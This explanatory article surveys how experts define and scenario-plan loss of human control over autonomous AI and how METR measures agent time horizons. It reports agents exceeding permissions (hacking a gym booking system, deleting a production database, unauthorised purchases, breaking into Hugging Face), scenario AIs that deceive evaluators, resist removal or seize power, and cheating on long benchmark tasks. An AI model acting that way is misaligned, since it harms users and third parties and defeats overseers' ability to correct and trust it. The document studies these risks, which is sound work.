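# Keeping or losing human control of autonomous computer systems: the scenarios and the signs that would tell them apart

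## What it means to keep or lose control of an autonomous system

Human control of autonomous systems is the ability of people to direct, constrain, correct and stop computer systems that act largely on their own. People have worried about losing it since the early days of computing. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised the concern, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science written with guidance from more than 100 experts. The worry has revived as companies have begun to sell AI systems that carry out whole tasks. Governments, research institutes and AI companies now plan with scenarios in which such systems do much of the world's work, and people either still direct them or no longer can. These scenarios define an autonomous system in fairly similar ways but differ much more on what it would mean to lose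 control of one.

### Autonomous systems

An autonomous system plans and acts towards a goal with little or no human input between steps. For example, after its owner presses a button, a robot vacuum cleaner works out a route, steers around chair legs and returns to its charger without further help.

An AI agent does something similar with software. *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (Global Issues, 2026) contrasts agents, which perform tasks independently on a user's behalf, with chatbots, which respond to questions or instructions. In *As AI agents act in unexpected ways, is 'rogue AI' really here?*, from the Turkish news agency Anadolu, Cornell University computer scientist John Thickstun says the defining feature of an agent is that it keeps working after the person steps away. The same article describes a 2026 case in which an Australian man used an agent to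 get a place in a heavily booked Pilates class. The agent reportedly hacked the gym's booking system, booked further ahead than the rules allowed, and cancelled another customer's reservation to move him up the waiting list.

The agent chose the steps toward a goal the man had set. Autonomy here means how much a system does, and has permission to do, before a person must decide something. A system gains autonomy as people connect it to more tools. The Indian Express notes in *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* that an agent that can read email, browse the web and run code can make mistakes whose consequences reach well beyond one conversation. Whether the man had also lost control of his agent depends on whose definition one uses.

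### Scenarios

A foresight scenario is a description of a possible future that planners can use to test their decisions. It is not a forecast, and it has no probability unless the writer assigns one. Scenarios usually come in sets that describe sharply different futures. Geden (2025) describes four for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the body that assesses climate science for governments, titled "Rise of the agents", "Superior truth machine", "Anticipatory resistance" and "Public backlash". Geden sets out the difficulties and opportunities each would create for the IPCC, then discusses the institution's options. Testing a plan against all four shows whether it would work in only one of them.

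Writers on AI risk also use "scenario" more narrowly, to mean an account of how one particular harm could happen. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, counted a passage as a scenario if it narrated in detail the events leading to an outcome, or argued in detail how an AI system could cause it. Such an account follows a single path to a bad outcome, whereas a set of foresight scenarios can also include futures in which people keep control.

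### Three definitions of loss of control

Three definitions are particularly authoritative because large groups of experts negotiated or reviewed them. The newest is in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 members appointed by the UN General Assembly. Another is in the *International AI Safety Report*. The third is in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which providers of the most advanced models can voluntarily follow to meet duties under the EU's AI Act.

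| Source | What has gone wrong | What it has gone wrong with | Must recovery be hard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | People cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop it | An autonomous AI system | No |
| Bengio and colleagues | It operates outside anyone's control | One or more general-purpose AI systems | Yes: extremely costly or impossible |
| European Commission | People lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut it down | A model | No |

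The last column makes the largest difference, as Stix and colleagues show with a real event. A coding agent wiped a company's entire production database, the live records its software ran on, despite instructions to change nothing. On a literal reading of the EU Code, this was loss of control because the user could not reliably direct the system. Under the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition it was not, because regaining control was simple. Stix and colleagues used the report's 2025 edition, which required that there be "no clear path to regaining control". The database case is still not loss of control under the 2026 wording, but cases where recovery is possible but ruinously expensive now are, which Stix and colleagues had found unclear in the older text.

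The UN panel's wording shares the phrase "reliably direct" with the Code, so a literal reader would classify the deleted database the same way under both. But the classification depends on how "or" is read, and neither wording settles that. If control is lost as soon as any one of the listed abilities fails, the deleted database counts as a loss of control. If all of them must fail together, it does not, because the user could still stop the agent.

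Stix and colleagues think that the Code's drafters never meant to include such small events. One of their reasons is that none of the worked-out scenarios they found in the literature ends in so little damage. This is weak evidence, since people who write AI scenarios tend to choose disasters. Their stronger reason is that the Code lists loss of control as a "systemic risk", a category for risks that have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale, and one deleted database has no such impact. A recital in the European Commission's text supports their reading. Under it, where the list of risks is in doubt, signatories should interpret it in light of the probability and severity of harm and the legal meaning of systemic risk.

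Some of the public argument about AI in 2026 is partly a disagreement about what it means to lose control. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, later said that "significant loss of control events" were already happening, according to the Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. Thickstun told Anadolu that the scenario in which AI becomes so capable that humans can no longer control it had not come to pass. Both can be right, because Russell was talking about an operator temporarily losing command of part of its own computing infrastructure, while Thickstun was talking about a general and lasting condition. The UN panel distinguished between the two in its brief on the incident, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, which does not estimate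 how likely severe loss of control is or when it might happen.

### Degrees of loss

"Loss of control" can describe both a deleted database and the end of human self-government, so a scale is useful. Stix and colleagues built one with two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which involves both keeping the system from taking further unintended actions and halting the damage it has already set going. They compare this to stopping a row of dominoes from falling further, which is a separate task from standing the fallen ones back up.

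They divide the space into three degrees:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. The deleted database belongs here. So does a purchase by OpenAI's agent Operator, which bought something without asking after its user had told it only to find the cheapest option.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. In a scenario by Kalra and Boudreaux called *CyberChain Reaction*, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl. People eventually pull the systems offline, though the AI resists removal and recovery is slow.
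- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

Only the second and third count as loss of control in their scheme. Deviation is there to mark what falls short of it.

To place the boundaries, they reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions. Of these, 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage, which they used as a stand-in for both severity and persistence. The lower boundary is about $1.4 billion, an inflation-adjusted threshold that US agencies had used in 2011 to decide when a cyberattack on data becomes a national-level event. The upper boundary is existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Eight of the 12 scenarios fell between the two, and the other four ended in extinction. The scale is logarithmic:

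score = 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

Extinction, priced at $550 trillion, scores 100, the mildest of the 12 scenarios, at $30 billion, scores about 71, and the lower boundary scores 62. A loss of a million dollars would score 41, so distances on the graph are a poor measure of differences in harm.

The scheme provides useful terms but is less reliable as a way of measuring loss of control. Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for both severity and persistence because they considered the two nearly equivalent for these 12 cases. Their graph therefore cannot show whether severity and persistence ever differ, though they surely can. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, points out that an unrecoverable outcome need not kill everyone and might instead leave humanity marginalised indefinitely. A permanent but milder loss has no obvious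 place among the three degrees, because bounded loss must be containable and strict loss must be maximally severe.

Both axes also measure harm, which is not quite the same as lost control. A system that nobody could switch off, but which had so far behaved well, would not register on either axis. Safety engineers would call that a hazardous state, because people's welfare would depend on a system they could not correct. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) report in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* that the literature more commonly treats loss of control as a hazardous state of this kind, while a rival view treats it as a harm in itself, whatever follows.

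Stix and colleagues also leave out human disempowerment, the slow loss of people's influence over their own affairs, because they consider it too uncertain for their method. They acknowledge that loss of control can be a "creeping problem", in which it is hard to identify when control was lost. The omission matters because disempowerment is one of the two main ways people could lose control.

### Abrupt and gradual loss

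People lose control abruptly when systems act against their operators' instructions and nobody can stop them in time. They lose it gradually when they hand over decisions until their formal authority no longer affects outcomes. During a gradual loss, the systems may still follow every order, but the people entitled to give orders no longer understand enough to give useful ones, or have stopped trying.

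Other writers classify loss of control slightly differently. Bengio and colleagues distinguish active loss, in which AI systems undermine human control, from passive loss, in which people rely on AI so heavily that their control weakens. Their chapter on loss of control covers only the active kind. Barrett and colleagues also distinguish by speed, separating a decisive takeover from a gradual accumulation of weaknesses, which may still end in a sudden loss of control when some event triggers it.

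Adversarial losses of control are usually fast and accidental ones slow, but there are exceptions. Gruetzemacher sorts cases only by whether they are adversarial or accidental. The accidental cases include gradual disempowerment, but also a crisis in which many automated systems interact faster than people can follow, which could be over in minutes. A system could also work against its operators slowly, over years. Gruetzemacher sorts by cause because the remedies differ. An automatic cut-out may be enough to stop an accidental spiral by breaking the links between the systems, whereas an adversary adapts to whatever its operators try.

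### Why autonomy and control vary separately

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) comes close to treating human control as something that shrinks as a system's autonomy grows. It argues that semi-autonomous systems keep some human control, while a system free to write and run its own code beyond preset limits could override that control. This is reasonable as a warning about risk, because every permission gives an agent more ways to do damage, and every step it takes alone removes a chance for a person to notice something wrong.

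Still, the two are different kinds of fact. Autonomy describes what a system does without asking. Control describes what people could make it do, or stop it doing, if they tried. Each can be high or low while the other stays put:

| | Control retained | Control lost |
|---|---|---|
| **Low autonomy** | A spelling checker proposes corrections, and the writer accepts or rejects each one. | Software recommends who should receive a welfare benefit. An official signs every decision but no longer has the time or knowledge to refuse one. |
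| **High autonomy** | A coding agent works all night on a copy of a company's software. Staff can halt it at any moment and throw the copy away. | An agent that runs a port's computers has locked out the administrators and resists removal. |

The coding agent may take thousands of steps without asking anyone, but the company gives up very little control because its safeguards (the copy, the limited access, the off switch) do not depend on the agent behaving well. Bengio and colleagues write that an active loss of control would require capabilities sufficient to undermine control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment environment that offers the opportunity. Autonomous operation is only one of the capabilities they name.

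The welfare office is the less familiar case because its software is hardly autonomous by the usual measure. Bengio and colleagues report evidence that people who formally make the decisions can lose the ability to disagree with AI. In one clinical study, doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after some months of working with it. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI. These are modest effects on single tasks, far less severe than an office being unable to reject its software's decisions. Bengio and colleagues consider it highly speculative for now that weakened individual judgement would have wider effects on society.

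## How scenario sets are built and where they place human control

Before writing any stories, scenario writers choose which factors will differ between the futures. Everything else either stays the same throughout or follows from those choices. A set of scenarios can therefore show autonomy and human control varying separately only if its writers allow for this when they choose the factors.

Two groups have explained their choices in enough detail to follow. The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) wrote the five futures in *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents five more, developed for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels.

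### From a list of uncertainties to a few stories

Scenario builders start with critical uncertainties, the factors that matter greatly to the outcome and are hard to predict. GO-Science expected the most capable models to keep improving for a few years in nearly any plausible future, so it made that an assumption of all five scenarios rather than a critical uncertainty. Through desk research and workshops, it listed 27 smaller uncertainties and grouped them into five broad ones: capability, access to AI systems, safety, level of use and geopolitics.

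The Centre for Future Generations started with 25 candidate factors and kept nine. It wanted them to be as independent of one another as possible, because a factor that always moves with another adds no new scenarios. It dropped job losses because they depend largely on how autonomous the systems are, and public backlash because it matters mainly through its effect on other factors, such as the chance of an international agreement.

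Each uncertainty then needs a set of possible outcomes. GO-Science gave each one two extreme outcomes for 2030, and admitted that this was unrealistically simple. The Centre used yes-or-no questions with definitions attached. "Automated AI R&D" is a yes if AI agents can make the whole process of AI research at least three times faster. "Scalable alignment" is a yes if someone knows a method that reliably makes AI systems share their developer's goals, even when the systems are too capable for people to give them accurate feedback. With n two-valued factors there are 2ⁿ combinations, so GO-Science had 32 possible futures and the Centre had 512.

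512 stories are too many to write, and many of the combinations make no sense. Both groups reduced the number with morphological analysis, a technique for working out which values of several factors can coexist. The analyst judges small groups of values instead of whole futures, which saves effort. With n two-valued factors there are 2n(n − 1) pairs of values to check, which is 40 for five factors and 144 for nine. If two values cannot occur together, the analyst drops every future that contains both. Each pair appears in a quarter of the combinations, so rejecting one pair removes 8 of the 32 futures for five factors, or 128 of the 512 for nine.

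A few judgements can therefore determine the final set, and some of them have little to do with logic. The Centre ruled out an escalating US–China race without automated AI research because it thought governments would not see enough at stake. It also left out futures in which anyone can download powerful models but nobody misuses them on a large scale. It did not think these futures unlikely, but it considered misuse more relevant to policymakers and wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable.

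The Centre's methodology is inconsistent about one of the combinations it rejected. The Centre ruled out a "narrow" American lead over China alongside a clear front-runner, unless there was an international agreement. Its list of factors defines a narrow lead as less than a year, but its explanation of the rejection says at least a year. Only a lead of less than a year conflicts with one developer being a year ahead of everyone else.

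Among the Centre's examples of pairings to discard, the most relevant to control is unsolved alignment without automated AI research. The Centre reasoned that without such automation, systems are less likely to become very capable and agentic, so unsolved alignment is less of a worry. This is reasonable for abrupt loss of control, where a system has to be capable enough to defeat its operators. But people can also lose control gradually, to software as ordinary as the welfare office's, and discarding such pairings makes a scenario set less likely to include gradual loss.

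Too many combinations usually remain even after this filtering. GO-Science had 13 left, and its experts voted for the five they found sufficiently diverse and interesting. The Centre grouped its remaining combinations by similarity into about ten families. Neither procedure measures probability, and the Centre considered attaching likelihoods but decided against it. If two out of five scenarios end badly, that reflects how people chose them and does not mean there is a 40% chance of disaster.

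Scenario teams write full narratives only after these steps, and the narratives restore some of the detail that the two-valued factors removed. GO-Science scored each future from 1 to 5 on every uncertainty and added turning points in 2025 that could lead to it. It left out any new action by the UK government so that officials could add their own policies and see what changed. It also avoided largely benign futures, so the absence of one does not mean that GO-Science thought it implausible. The Centre wrote its stories year by year, and some share an opening until an event separates them.

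Experts then review the drafts, and sometimes they change which scenarios are included. The Centre had assumed that an AI arms race would lead to acute conflict, but reviewers argued that the great powers might settle into a long and wary restraint, so it wrote a scenario for each outcome. GO-Science consulted more than 70 experts, but it worked quickly to be ready for the summit and warns that it may have missed some evidence.

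The field is small, and some people have worked on more than one scenario set. The Centre's reviewers included Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*. The Centre also credits contributions from Hamish Hobbs and Dexter Docherty, who later wrote scenarios for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Agreement among these sets is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if separate groups had reached it independently.

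### Two futures with the same capability

GO-Science gave its five futures these scores:

| | Unpredictable Advanced AI | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | AI Disrupts the Workforce | AI "Wild West" | AI Disappoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Capability** | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| **Open access** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| **Safety** | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| **Use** | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| **Global cooperation** | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

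Neither autonomy nor control has its own row. GO-Science counted autonomy as part of capability. At the low end of that axis, systems respond to requests under human oversight, and at the high end they act without human input and can set their own goals. It counted controllability as part of safety, along with how well people understand a model's workings, whether its behaviour fits society's values, how well it works in unfamiliar settings, and how far people let it run critical systems such as power plants. These axes make it hard to describe a very capable system that people choose to keep under close control.

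The scenarios "Unpredictable Advanced AI" and "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge" both score 5 for capability but differ by three points on safety. In "Unpredictable Advanced AI", open-source developers combine several narrow systems into agents that can plan and carry out long, complex tasks. Once a user sets a goal, the agents choose their own sub-goals and learn to use whatever software they need. Some agents pirate software or hijack other people's computing power. Most users try to limit the side effects, but some have accidents and others deliberately attack hospitals and infrastructure. By 2030, intelligence services know of terrorist groups using the agents to develop biological weapons.

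In "Knife's Edge", a large technology company launches a service it calls artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that can do almost any task. The system works on the same task for days or weeks with little or no oversight. It has passed the agreed safety checks, most people are happy to use it, and businesses have built it into their work. But evaluators have little confidence that they could detect deception, and they cannot tell whether the system is safe or is behaving safely only because it has recognised the tests. Some researchers fear that it could bypass its safeguards and start improving its own code.

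The scores show that high capability can go with strong or weak safeguards, but they are a poor guide to who is in control. In "Unpredictable Advanced AI", many people direct their own agents well enough, and some of the worst harm comes from agents doing what attackers want, but authorities can no longer recall the tools or restrain their use after release. In "Knife's Edge", one company can still restrict access, but nobody knows whether the system would accept correction, and switching it off would disrupt an economy that depends on it.

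GO-Science thinks "Knife's Edge" has the most potential of the five scenarios to end in catastrophe, even though only one of the others scores higher on safety. Its safety score of 4 is fair for the safeguards people have built and the tests the system has passed. But the score doesn't measure whether people could stop the system if they tried, and the scenario ends before anyone finds out. Two worlds could have the same five scores even if the system in one accepts correction and the system in the other is waiting for a chance to resist it.

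A scenario can also score high on safety and still involve a slower loss of human control. "AI Disrupts the Workforce" scores 5 because its systems behave as their operators expect. But firms in the story rush those systems into their decision-making without effective ways to detect bias, and the people subject to those decisions suffer as a result.

The set also has no scenario that combines tightly held systems with poor safety. The two scenarios with open access score 1 and 2 for safety, and the three with tightly held systems score 4 or 5. Yet GO-Science's experts thought high capability fitted best with both controlled access and weaker safety. The set therefore does not cover a company that loses control of its own agents during a test, as OpenAI did in July 2026.

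GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) replaced the five futures and rearranged the factors. There are now six factors, because the effect on jobs is a separate one. "Adoption" covers how much autonomy people will grant to AI, which helps to distinguish a system's capabilities from what people let it do. "Safety" has become "Security", which covers whether AI stays controllable and acts as intended, and how well malicious people exploit it. A low score could therefore reflect either a loss of control or successful misuse.

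The new set comes closer to varying autonomy and control separately. People remain "in the loop" for most tasks in "Augmented Growth", meaning they still take part in decisions, while in "Transformation Economy" they are mostly out of it. Security is among the stronger scores in both scenarios, so GO-Science evidently does not equate leaving the loop with losing control. It places severe risk from misaligned systems in a fifth scenario, "Take-Off", in which AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. But it also warns that AI outside human control, or human dependence on AI, could do significant harm without any dramatic gain in capability, so the risk of losing control is not limited to "Take-Off".

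### Control as a consequence

*The future of AI*, the web edition of the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios, sorts five scenarios by the speed and concentration of AI development. On speed, either automated research drives rapid progress towards fully autonomous, general-purpose agents, or progress levels off and AI settles into narrower uses. On concentration, either a single dominant actor develops advanced AI or several competitors do. Each scenario has two endings.

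| Scenario | One ending | The other ending |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | *A bright winter*: investment collapses, and AI becomes a cheap and widely available tool | *Decentralised mayhem*: people strip the safeguards from an open model that nobody can recall |
| Big AI | *The agent economy*: agents handle projects lasting hours, with frequent guidance from people | *Silicon blackmail*: a few American firms become so essential that they can threaten Europe with withdrawal |
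| Diplomacy | *Licensed utopia*: researchers solve alignment, and a treaty licenses a few developers | *Unstable pause*: the US and China begin to loosen a moratorium while alignment lags behind |
| Arms race | *Hot war*: largely automated command systems strike back within seconds | *Multipolar world*: three blocs watch one another's AI |
| Take-off | *The cognitive revolution*: AI runs a prosperous economy and regularly consults people | *Loss of control*: AI systems kill or coerce leaders, then build a successor with its own aims |

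In these scenarios, people keep or lose control as the stories unfold; control is not one of the axes. This spared the Centre from having to decide in advance what losing control would look like, and the set contains several versions of it. In "Hot war", commanders defer more and more decisions to machines because human judgement is too slow. In "Silicon blackmail", companies, rather than their software, take away much of Europe's freedom to act.

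In "Diplomacy", people lose control of an agent but recover. A user tells the agent, Nova, to make quick profits from cryptocurrency. It copies itself to rented servers and collects about $140,000, mainly through scams and theft, before its developer and the authorities shut the copies down. This would score about 35 on the damage scale of Stix and colleagues, far below the 62 at which they begin to call an event a loss of control. The incident matters in the story because it frightens governments into cooperating.

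The disadvantage is that a scenario's position on the two axes, speed and concentration, does not determine whether people keep control. The endings of "Take-off" share the same history up to early 2030, by which time AI systems run whole organisations and the people with leadership titles mostly approve what the systems recommend. The endings differ because the systems broadly mean well in "The cognitive revolution", whereas in "Loss of control" most of them have only been pretending to, and they wait until 2032 to act. "Scalable alignment" was one of the Centre's nine underlying factors, but the two axes do not show it.

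The names of the endings can also mislead. "The cognitive revolution" sounds like the future in which people keep control, but it looks like a gradual loss of control. The Centre writes that governments retain a degree of control, but many people withdraw from civic life because they can no longer shape or even understand what is happening, and AI systems sometimes put resources towards aims of their own, such as solving mathematical problems. People have arguably lost control in both endings, and the difference is how well they fare without it.

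Someone living through the years these scenarios describe would also have little evidence to go on. In 2027, a few researchers at one company suspect that their systems are too well behaved, but their lie detectors rely on older models that may have learned the same deceptions. The Centre for Future Generations does include one measurable difference in its projections. In "Loss of control", the computing power used for training grows faster than trend in 2031 and 2032, as AI systems gather power. This faster growth is an assumption, and it would be a very late warning.

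The OECD's scenarios have even less to do with control. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four paths for AI progress, from stalled to accelerated, as a baseline for analysing later developments and their effects. It describes the paths using the OECD's trial AI Capability Indicators, which rate what AI systems can do against human abilities. Autonomy can enter such a scheme as an ability, since a more capable system can complete more work unaided. Whoever uses the baseline has to work out how much of that autonomy people would permit and whether they could take it back. This separates the forecast of technology from the forecast of human choices, but readers cannot assume that people lose control on the fastest path or keep it on the slowest.

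### Control as the dividing question

Other authors put control at the centre. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It is closer to a branching forecast than to a scenario set, because they aimed for predictive accuracy. They wrote a single storyline in stages, each building on the one before, rather than generating combinations and discarding the inconsistent ones. After finishing it, they added a more hopeful branch that starts from roughly the same premises.

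In the story, an American company called OpenBrain has handed most of its AI research to a system named Agent-4. By October 2027, the company's safety staff have worrying but inconclusive evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. A Chinese rival is close behind, and a committee of company and government figures must decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

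In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4 after quick fixes make the warning signs disappear. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to Agent-4, and in 2030 the AI wipes out humanity. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts Agent-4, brings in outside researchers, and finds that it has been deceiving its makers. The company then shuts Agent-4 down and builds systems whose reasoning people can read.

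This fork differs from the one in the Centre's "Take-off". In *AI 2027* the system is misaligned in both endings and the human response varies. In "Take-off" people press ahead in both endings and the systems' real aims vary. Put together, the two stories cover three of four possibilities:

| | People carry on | People stop and check |
|---|---|---|
| **The systems are misaligned** | The "race" ending; "Loss of control" | The "slowdown" ending |
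| **The systems are broadly trustworthy** | "The cognitive revolution" | Neither story |

The empty cell is a false alarm, in which people halt a system that would have served them well and perhaps fall behind a rival as a result. A real committee would not know which row it was in, so it would have to weigh the harm of a false alarm against the harm of continuing with a misaligned system. *AI 2027* shows only the second. Its fork is still valuable because it ties the outcome to a decision that identifiable people make on incomplete evidence, whereas nobody in "Take-off" gets an equally clear moment to choose.

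In *Life 3.0* (2017), the MIT physicist Max Tegmark described twelve possible aftermaths of the attempt to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. He compared them in a table that records whether humans exist, whether they are in control, and whether they are safe and happy. People can have some of these without the others. Under a "benevolent dictator", an AI runs society and people are safe but not in control. With an "enslaved god", people confine and control a superintelligence, and whether that goes well depends on what those people want. Tegmark rated people as partially in control under a "gatekeeper" AI, which interferes only as much as it must to prevent another superintelligence.

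A table like this helps readers decide which futures they would want, but it is less useful for working out which one is coming, because Tegmark compared end states and not the routes to them. The table doesn't show how a society would get from the present to a gatekeeper, or what it would notice on the way.

For *The Future of Human Agency* (2023), Pew Research Center and Elon University asked whether smart machines, bots and AI systems in 2035 would be designed to let people easily be in control of most technology-aided decisions relevant to their lives. Pew emailed invitations to more than 10,000 experts and members of the interested public, and 540 people answered at least one question on the online form, which was open from 29 June to 8 August 2022. According to Elon University's *Imagining the Internet Center/Pew Research report*, 56% expected that the systems would not be designed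 to allow such control, and 44% expected that they would.

The result is not a reliable forecast. About one in twenty invitations got a response, and people with strong views may have been more likely to reply. Pew calls the canvass nonscientific. The respondents were not a random sample, so the margin of error of about four points for a random sample of 540 does not apply. The canvass also closed before ChatGPT was released in November 2022, so the respondents had not seen the systems that now dominate the subject.

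The question's wording is a bigger problem than its sample. A respondent could answer no because control would be possible but not easy, or because it would cover some decisions but not most. The question is also about how companies will design their products, not whether people will use the controls. Stephen Downes, one of the respondents, expected in his published reply, *The Future of Human Agency* (2023), that technology allowing people to be in control would exist, but thought it not at all clear that people would use it. He also expected some decisions, such as whether a lender lets someone buy a large item on credit, to be out of the borrower's hands in any case. The 56% is therefore not the share of respondents who expect AI to escape human control.

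### Control for some people and not for others

Many of the pessimists in Pew's canvass were worried about other people. In Pew Research Center's *Expert essays on human agency and digital life*, the forecaster Paul Saffo argues that AI systems will never be truly autonomous because they will always work for someone other than the user. A ride-hailing algorithm, for example, works for the company, which uses it to find the highest fare a passenger will accept. If a form records only whether humans are in control, someone filling it in could answer yes because the company is in control or no because the passenger isn't.

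Jamais Cascio of the Institute for the Future offered three scenarios for 2035 in the same collection, and none of them fits a two-way split between keeping and losing control. In the one he thought would be most common, people wrongly believe that they are in control. They choose freely among the options they are shown, but a system has already removed those it could not represent or classified as obviously mistaken. How much this matters depends on whether people can still choose something the system left out. In another scenario, people know that machines make the important decisions and are content with this because they have seen how badly humans decide. In the last, a very small number of people with AI assistance control decisions that once involved hundreds or thousands. Cascio expected several of these scenarios to exist side by side.

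The last case recurs in sets that otherwise have little in common. In the hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, humanity survives, but a small committee commands the most powerful AI systems. Tegmark's table includes a future called "1984", in which a human-run surveillance state permanently bans certain kinds of AI research. Humans are in control there in the sense that no machine is, but most of the population could reasonably say that they have no control. The Centre's "Licensed utopia" is a much milder example, in which a treaty keeps AI safe but many people worry about how much power the few licensed firms are accumulating.

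Control can also differ from one kind of decision to another. The computer scientist Raymond Perrault told Pew that people should stay in control where an error is more likely or its consequences are worse. He expected them to delegate simple investments but not the choice of a house, and never to automate life-and-death medical decisions completely. A society that delegated the decisions it cared about most might be far worse off than one that followed his advice, even if both delegated the same large number of decisions.

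Scenario writers have a practical reason for not distinguishing who holds control and over which decisions. Asking separately about developers, governments and the general public, for both everyday and critical decisions, would take six yes-or-no questions and produce 64 combinations, twice as many as GO-Science had to narrow down for its whole set. A single question about whether "humans" are in control is far easier to handle, but it puts a future in which voters can still overrule the machines in the same category as one in which only a dozen officials can.

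## Measuring how autonomously a system acts

Scenario writers often use "autonomy" for several things that can change separately, including what a system can do unaided, what its operators permit it to do, and how often a person checks its work. Researchers have mostly measured what systems can do unaided, and there is much less data on permissions and checking.

### What a system can do unaided

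METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed the best-known measure, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The time horizon rates an AI agent by how long people take to do the tasks the agent can complete. If a model has a 50% time horizon of four hours, METR expects it to succeed half the time at tasks that take a human expert four hours.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the work, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. The task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times, so if one expert took two hours and another took eight, it would count as a four-hour task. METR then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, which predicts the chance of success from the task's length. One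 way to write the curve is:

p(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose an agent succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. A curve with h = 4 hours and b = 1 fits these results exactly. The agent's 50% horizon is four hours and its 80% horizon is one hour. Extending the curve to 99% success gives a horizon of less than two and a half minutes. The ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons was similar for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, puts its 50% horizon at about 16 hours, and Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts its 80% horizon at four hours.

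Horizons have grown quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a horizon of four minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In January, METR (2026) estimated that horizons had doubled every 196.5 days since 2019, but every 130.8 days since 2023. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the new figures show that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is about tenfold growth a year, compared with about sevenfold at the 130.8-day doubling time METR reported in January.

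### What the time horizon leaves out

METR describes "time horizon" as a measure of a task's difficulty, though the name misleads many readers into thinking it means how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. An agent with a short horizon could also run unattended for weeks if the work were easy and repetitive. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

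Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that the main weakness of these systems is unreliability. METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends, so it expects horizons at higher levels of reliability to do the same. This reasonably addresses the rate of progress, but not Marcus's point about how reliable the systems are now. Someone deciding whether to leave an agent alone with a company's accounts needs to know how often it fails now, but METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

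An agent with a 50% success rate may succeed reliably on some tasks and fail reliably on others. METR looked at a GPT-5 agent with a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An operator who could tell these groups apart in advance could give the agent much more freedom than the average suggests.

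The estimates are also imprecise for the strongest models. Lee points out that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, leaving few that could show the limit of its ability. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and the November update added much longer tasks. Cheating is another problem with long tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* cites a METR finding that at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks over eight hours were illegitimate.

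The time a task takes people is an uneven measure of how difficult it is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A steady doubling time does not necessarily mean steady progress in the underlying ability.

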